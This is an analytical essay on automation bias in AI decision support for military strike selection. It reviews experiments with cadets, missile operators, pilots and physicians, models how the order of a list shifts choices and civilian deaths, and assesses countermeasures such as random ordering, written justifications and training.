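Kahn and colleagues treat the third row as evidence of algorithm aversion, but it probably exaggerates how often people rejected good advice. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 easier rounds with AI advice of any kind. The study counted 516. If about half of those came with correct advice, cadets kept their original answer in nearly nine out of ten of the rounds with correct advice, most likely because most had already answered correctly.

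The cadets also paid attention to how reliable the adviser was supposed to be. They changed their answer in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The civilians changed theirs about equally often either way.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that West Point's training reduced the bias. The cadets knew more about AI than the civilians and were much better at the task. In practice, they got 77% correct, while the civilians got 52%, which is close to guessing. The statistical model adjusts for both differences, but others could still explain the result. The cadets were also not yet officers, and no lives depended on their answers.

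The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time. A deployed military system should be right far more often, which could make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. The radiologists, who first received ten correct suggestions, followed wrong advice much more often than the cadets did.

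The experiment also did not test omissions, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. They received a single recommendation on a question with a right answer, whereas the commander chooses among several options and there may be no right answer.

### Measuring bias among acceptable options

If options A, B and C are all acceptable, a commander who chooses any of them has not followed wrong advice. A test like the one at West Point would therefore detect no automation bias, even if the commander read only the first option.

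Accuracy can hide bias even when there is a right answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a text contained a certain theme. The experiment measured how well they could tell texts with the theme from texts without it, and separately measured how readily they said yes. Two people can be equally accurate even if one says yes too often and the other too rarely. But researchers can use this method only if they know which texts contain the theme, and no equivalent fact settles whether A or C is better.

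When the options are all acceptable, researchers can test whether the screen influences the choice by keeping the options the same and changing how they are presented. If commanders then choose differently, the presentation must have influenced their choices.

Suppose an exercise shows commanders A, B and C in random order and 60% take the first strike on the list. If the order made no difference, only a third would do so. Assume that a share b of commanders always takes the first strike and that the rest ignore the order. Then:

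0.6 = b + (1 − b) × 1/3

b = (0.6 − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3) = 0.4

Forty percent of commanders choose the first strike option regardless of what it is. The other 60% choose it a third of the time, but only by coincidence.

Now suppose that the commanders who ignore the order divide evenly among the three strikes. The order of the list then has a large effect on the results:

| First on the list | Choose A | Choose B | Choose C | Expected deaths per strike | Average advantage |
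|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 20% | 20% | 4.6 | 78 |
| B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 3.8 | 70 |
| C | 20% | 20% | 60% | 2.6 | 62 |
| Random order | 33% | 33% | 33% | 3.7 | 70 |

Over a hundred such strikes, listing A first instead of C would add 200 expected deaths, even though every commander chose an admissible strike. The programmer who set the order might not even think of it as a decision. American targeting doctrine already calls for listing weapon solutions in order of effectiveness, which would put A first.

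The model is crude because most people probably lean towards the first option to some degree, rather than always taking it or ignoring the order. The estimate also needs a lot of data. With 30 independent choices, a result of 60% would be compatible with a value of b anywhere from about 14% to 66%. With 300, the range would be about 32% to 48%.

A commander can reasonably take the first strike listed if A and C are on a par, since the order is then no worse a way to choose between them than a coin toss. But a commander who does this out of habit will also launch E when E is listed first by mistake.

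### Do people take the first option?

In December 1995 an American Airlines crew, running very late, accepted an unfamiliar approach to Cali in Colombia. The captain typed the first letter of the next navigation point and accepted the computer's first suggestion, which was 132 miles from Cali. The aircraft turned towards it. The crew noticed that something was wrong and turned back, but the aircraft hit a mountain and only four people survived. Cummings and colleagues regard automation bias as a clear contributor to the accident.

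Experiments give mixed results on how commonly people favor the first options in a list. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compared people and language models choosing from lists in random order, and the people preferred early positions far more than most of the models did. But in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who answered multiple-choice questions in random order picked the first answer only 20.9% of the time, less than the 25% expected by chance. They picked it 38.2% of the time in one set of questions, but the first answer in that set was always correct.

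*The Basic B\*\*\* Effect* (2025) also found little effect of order. People chose films, books or podcasts from lists either randomly ordered or sorted by ChatGPT, and the order made no significant difference to how varied or unusual their choices were.

The type of task may explain some of the disagreement. People taking a quiz have a reason to read every option because they know only one is right, while people who just need an acceptable option can stop at the first one they find. A commander with a list of approved strikes and little time is closer to the second group.

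Records of real decisions cannot easily show whether the order of options affects the choice. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, reports on 102,059 online consultations in which clinicians could see a list of possible diagnoses from an AI system. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84.2% of consultations and the top one in 60.9%, so when they chose from the list, they took the top diagnosis about 72% of the time. They might have been biased toward the top diagnosis, or it might usually have been right. Military records would have the same problem unless the software had shuffled the options.

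Ordinary software design encourages people to take the first option. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) advises putting the most likely option first and, where it makes sense, selecting it in advance, so that people can proceed "without reading through every option". This helps someone picking a suggested reply to a message, but on a targeting screen it would make launching the first strike listed easier than considering the others.

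### The Tomahawk experiment

One of the best-known military experiments on automation bias used a ranked list, although later accounts don't always make this clear. The US Navy was developing a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. If an enemy missile launcher suddenly appeared, an operator would have to decide which of many missiles to divert from its original target.

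Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested a paper version of the display on 64 engineering students. Each student did the task twice, with a different sheet each time. One sheet showed only which missiles could reach the new target and how much time was left to redirect each one. The other also used circles to rank three candidates from best to worst. For half the students, a briefing contained intelligence that the ranking did not take into account and that made its recommendation wrong.

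The students decided faster with the ranking, but their overall accuracy did not change significantly. They made significantly more mistakes when the ranking's recommendation was wrong than when it was right.

Cummings and colleagues say a 2004 report on the same kind of task tested an aid that recommended a single course of action. In the experiment with Guerlain, however, the aid ranked three missiles and was compared with having no recommendation. That experiment therefore cannot show that several options are safer than one, but it suggests that people may follow a ranked list even when they have information that contradicts it.

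Cummings and Guerlain responded by removing the ranking from the next prototype. The software would still find every missile that could reach the target, but the operator would compare them without a recommendation. This design is close to the system in which a filter removes the worse strikes and leaves the rest unranked.

### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, who adapted the older scale of automation to weapons, set out a shorter version in 2018. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, describes five levels:

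1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

Sharkey considers the first level ideal and the last three unacceptable. Choosing from a list "could be acceptable", but only if the person really deliberates about whether each attack is necessary, appropriate and permissible, which requires enough time and freedom from distraction. A ranked list is "particularly problematic", because automation bias could lead people to accept the top target.

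A system that offers A, B and C fits Sharkey's second level best, although his list contains different targets rather than ways of striking one target. The condition about deliberation matters more than the number of options. A commander who takes the first option on the list in five seconds is behaving much like someone approving a single recommendation.

Sharkey rejects approval of a single target partly because of Cummings's Tomahawk research. If that evidence comes from the experiment with the ranked list, it supports the warning about rankings better than it supports the claim that lists are safer than single recommendations.

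### One recommendation or several

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this difference directly, though with doctors, in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and treating it often means deciding how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure.

In the study, 228 critical care physicians worked through four to six difficult cases, each with 14 to 16 possible treatments. Some physicians saw one AI recommendation, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw one to three options to avoid. Every physician also did one case without AI. Five experts had rated every treatment beforehand, so the researchers could count how often the physicians chose one of the best-rated.

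| What the physicians saw | Chose one of the best treatments | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. Physicians given one recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid, but their lead over those given options to consider could be due to chance.

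Physicians who saw several AI treatment options chose one of them 38.5% of the time, while physicians without AI chose one of the same treatments 15.6% of the time. The effect did not differ significantly between good lists and poor ones. Physicians who saw a single recommendation also moved towards it, but when it was poor they often changed part of it, for instance keeping the fluids and adjusting the drugs. This usually gave a better treatment.

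Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation let physicians give more attention to the patient, while comparing several options took effort. One participant wrote that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". An admissible set is likely to provoke the same complaint, because the options left in it often favour opposing aims.

The experiment counts against the idea that several options automatically make people more critical. It also suggests that commanders should be able to alter a plan, since changing a poor recommendation was what helped the physicians. It doesn't show that commanders should be offered only one strike option, because the AI performed badly in these cases and an admissible set is meant to contain only reasonable options.

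### Not looking beyond the list

A suggestion can also keep people from considering other options, because they have less reason to look once they have a workable one. In a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, airline pilots used a planning tool to change their route during a flight. According to Cummings and colleagues, pilots who received a computer-generated plan relied on it too much and accepted plans that were significantly worse than the best available.

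Longer lists can have a similar effect. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021) asked 22 physicians to read 16 cases and write down up to three likely diagnoses for each within two minutes. Half also saw a list of ten possible diagnoses from an AI system. Of the diagnoses they wrote down, 70.2% were on that list, compared with 55.1% for physicians who had not seen it.

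In half of the cases, the correct diagnosis was missing from the list. Even then, 56% of the diagnoses from physicians who saw the list were on it, about 15 percentage points more than without it. The effect was larger for the third diagnosis physicians gave than for the first. Perhaps they came up with the most likely diagnosis themselves and used the list to fill the remaining spaces. A commander might likewise think of one strike without help and take the alternatives from the screen.

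But lists can also widen a search. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* describes a test in which clinicians listed possible diagnoses and then revised their lists with the help of an AI system called AMIE. After the revision, the share of lists with the top quality score rose from 29% to 49%, and the lists were more comprehensive. The clinicians could add the AI's suggestions to ideas they had already written down, whereas a commander who may choose only from the options on the screen cannot add any of their own.

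### Staying close to the first number

Anchoring is the tendency to start from an initial figure or idea and adjust it too little when new information arrives. For example, a screen might show six expected deaths for strike A, and the commander might then learn that three times as many people are in the area as the estimate assumed. The estimate should rise to 18, but a commander who starts from six may stop at ten.

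Even a commander who read the whole list carefully might then still consider A, although tripling every estimate leaves only C admissible.

Cummings and colleagues see anchoring in the American cruiser USS Vincennes's attack on an Iranian airliner in 1988, which killed all 290 people on board. The crew first took the airliner for an attacking fighter, then discounted the published airline timetable and evidence that the plane was climbing. They anchored on their own guess rather than on a machine's figure. Kahn and colleagues cite the attack as an example of the opposite of automation bias. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew rejected the result, so teaching crews to distrust their screens would not have helped.

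### Countermeasures and their costs

**Random order** prevents the designer from favouring one strike by listing it first. In the worked example, it would reduce expected deaths per strike from 4.6 with A first to 3.7. It doesn't make anyone read more carefully, and commanders who take the first option will launch a random strike. Two officers discussing "option two" can also misunderstand each other if their lists are in different orders.

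Listing the strike with the fewest expected deaths first would reduce civilian deaths, to 2.6 per strike in the example. It would also push commanders towards C, so an armed force should adopt it openly as policy. The duty to take precautions supports this, since the duty can rule out A in favour of C but not the reverse. A commander who prefers A can still choose it. But if C is on the list only because its estimate is too low, this order makes a strike based on that mistake more likely.

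Removing the ranking addresses a different problem from shuffling the options, because a list in random order still contains a recommendation if one strike is starred as "best" or already selected. The Tomahawk experiment supports leaving such signals out, although the students decided faster with the ranking. The software can still show the figures side by side without combining them into a score.

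**Showing removed options** gives commanders a chance to notice an omission caused by an error, such as D's wrong estimate, but the wording of the label can put them off a good option. In the sepsis experiment, physicians became less likely to choose treatments shown as ones to avoid, even when they were good. They chose them 15.5% of the time without AI and 4.1% with the warning. "Removed because B has more advantage and fewer expected deaths" is better than "Avoid" because it gives the commander a claim to check.

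Removing options can also make the remaining ones look better than they are. In an experiment described in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people who saw an alternative alongside the AI's suggestion relied on wrong suggestions about as much as people who saw no alternative, possibly because the alternative was even worse whenever the suggestion was wrong. A bad strike option could similarly reassure a commander if it appears next to a worse one.

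**Written reasons** have some of the best evidence behind them. Cummings describes an experiment from 2000 in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told people in a flight simulation that they would have to justify their strategies and results. These people made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. The reason has to address the trade-off between A and C, because a commander could copy "A is the most effective" from the screen.

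Commanders should have to write the same amount whichever option they choose, even if they reject the whole list. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. A rule that requires an explanation only from commanders who reject the list or pass over the first option will increase the bias it was meant to reduce. The main drawbacks of requiring the same writing for every choice are the time it takes and the risk that officers will paste the same sentence into every form.

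A specific person also has to remain responsible. Research on "social loafing" shows that people feel less responsible for a task when they work in a group. Cummings cites this research and suggests involving as few people as possible in the decision. This conflicts with using a larger staff to catch errors. An armed force could let several people check a strike but require one named officer to give the reason for choosing it.

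A minimum wait before the launch button works could stop commanders from immediately accepting the first strike option. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang et al., 2024), a paper on decision support for pilots, describes forced waiting as effective but unpopular with users. Users also dislike having to decide before they see the machine's advice. A ninety-second wait on each of 1,000 strikes would take 25 hours of commanders' time, which many commanders could easily share. But the wait would be dangerous if missiles were approaching, and a commander could spend it looking at something else.

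Training might help commanders understand when the software is likely to be wrong. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends standards that users must meet before operating a system. However, it also compares Airbus and Boeing aircraft and concludes that interface design contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Cummings notes conflicting evidence on whether training reduces the bias. The cadets' results are promising, but nobody has shown that training taught them to resist wrong advice or would affect how they use a list of options.

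Training should therefore include the kinds of error a planning system will make. Officers could practise with an old population estimate, a missing workshop or a list that contains no acceptable strike. Anchoring needs its own exercises, in which a fact changes after the figures appear and officers have to recalculate them. These exercises take time away from other training, and officers may need to repeat them whenever the software changes.

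Planting bad options in an exercise can show whether any of this works. Besides lists on which every strike is excessive, the exercise could include lists with a single excessive strike at the top. The share of commanders who launch that strike would help show why they take the first option. For example, 40% of commanders might always take the first strike when all three on the list are acceptable. If 40% also launch the planted strike, they are probably not reading the list. If only 5% launch it, most of those who took the first acceptable strike are reading the list and using the order only to settle close choices.

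Occasional planted errors might also keep people alert, given Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate automation, but too many would lead commanders to distrust good options. Planted errors should appear only in exercises, because in a real operation someone might launch one of the flawed strikes.
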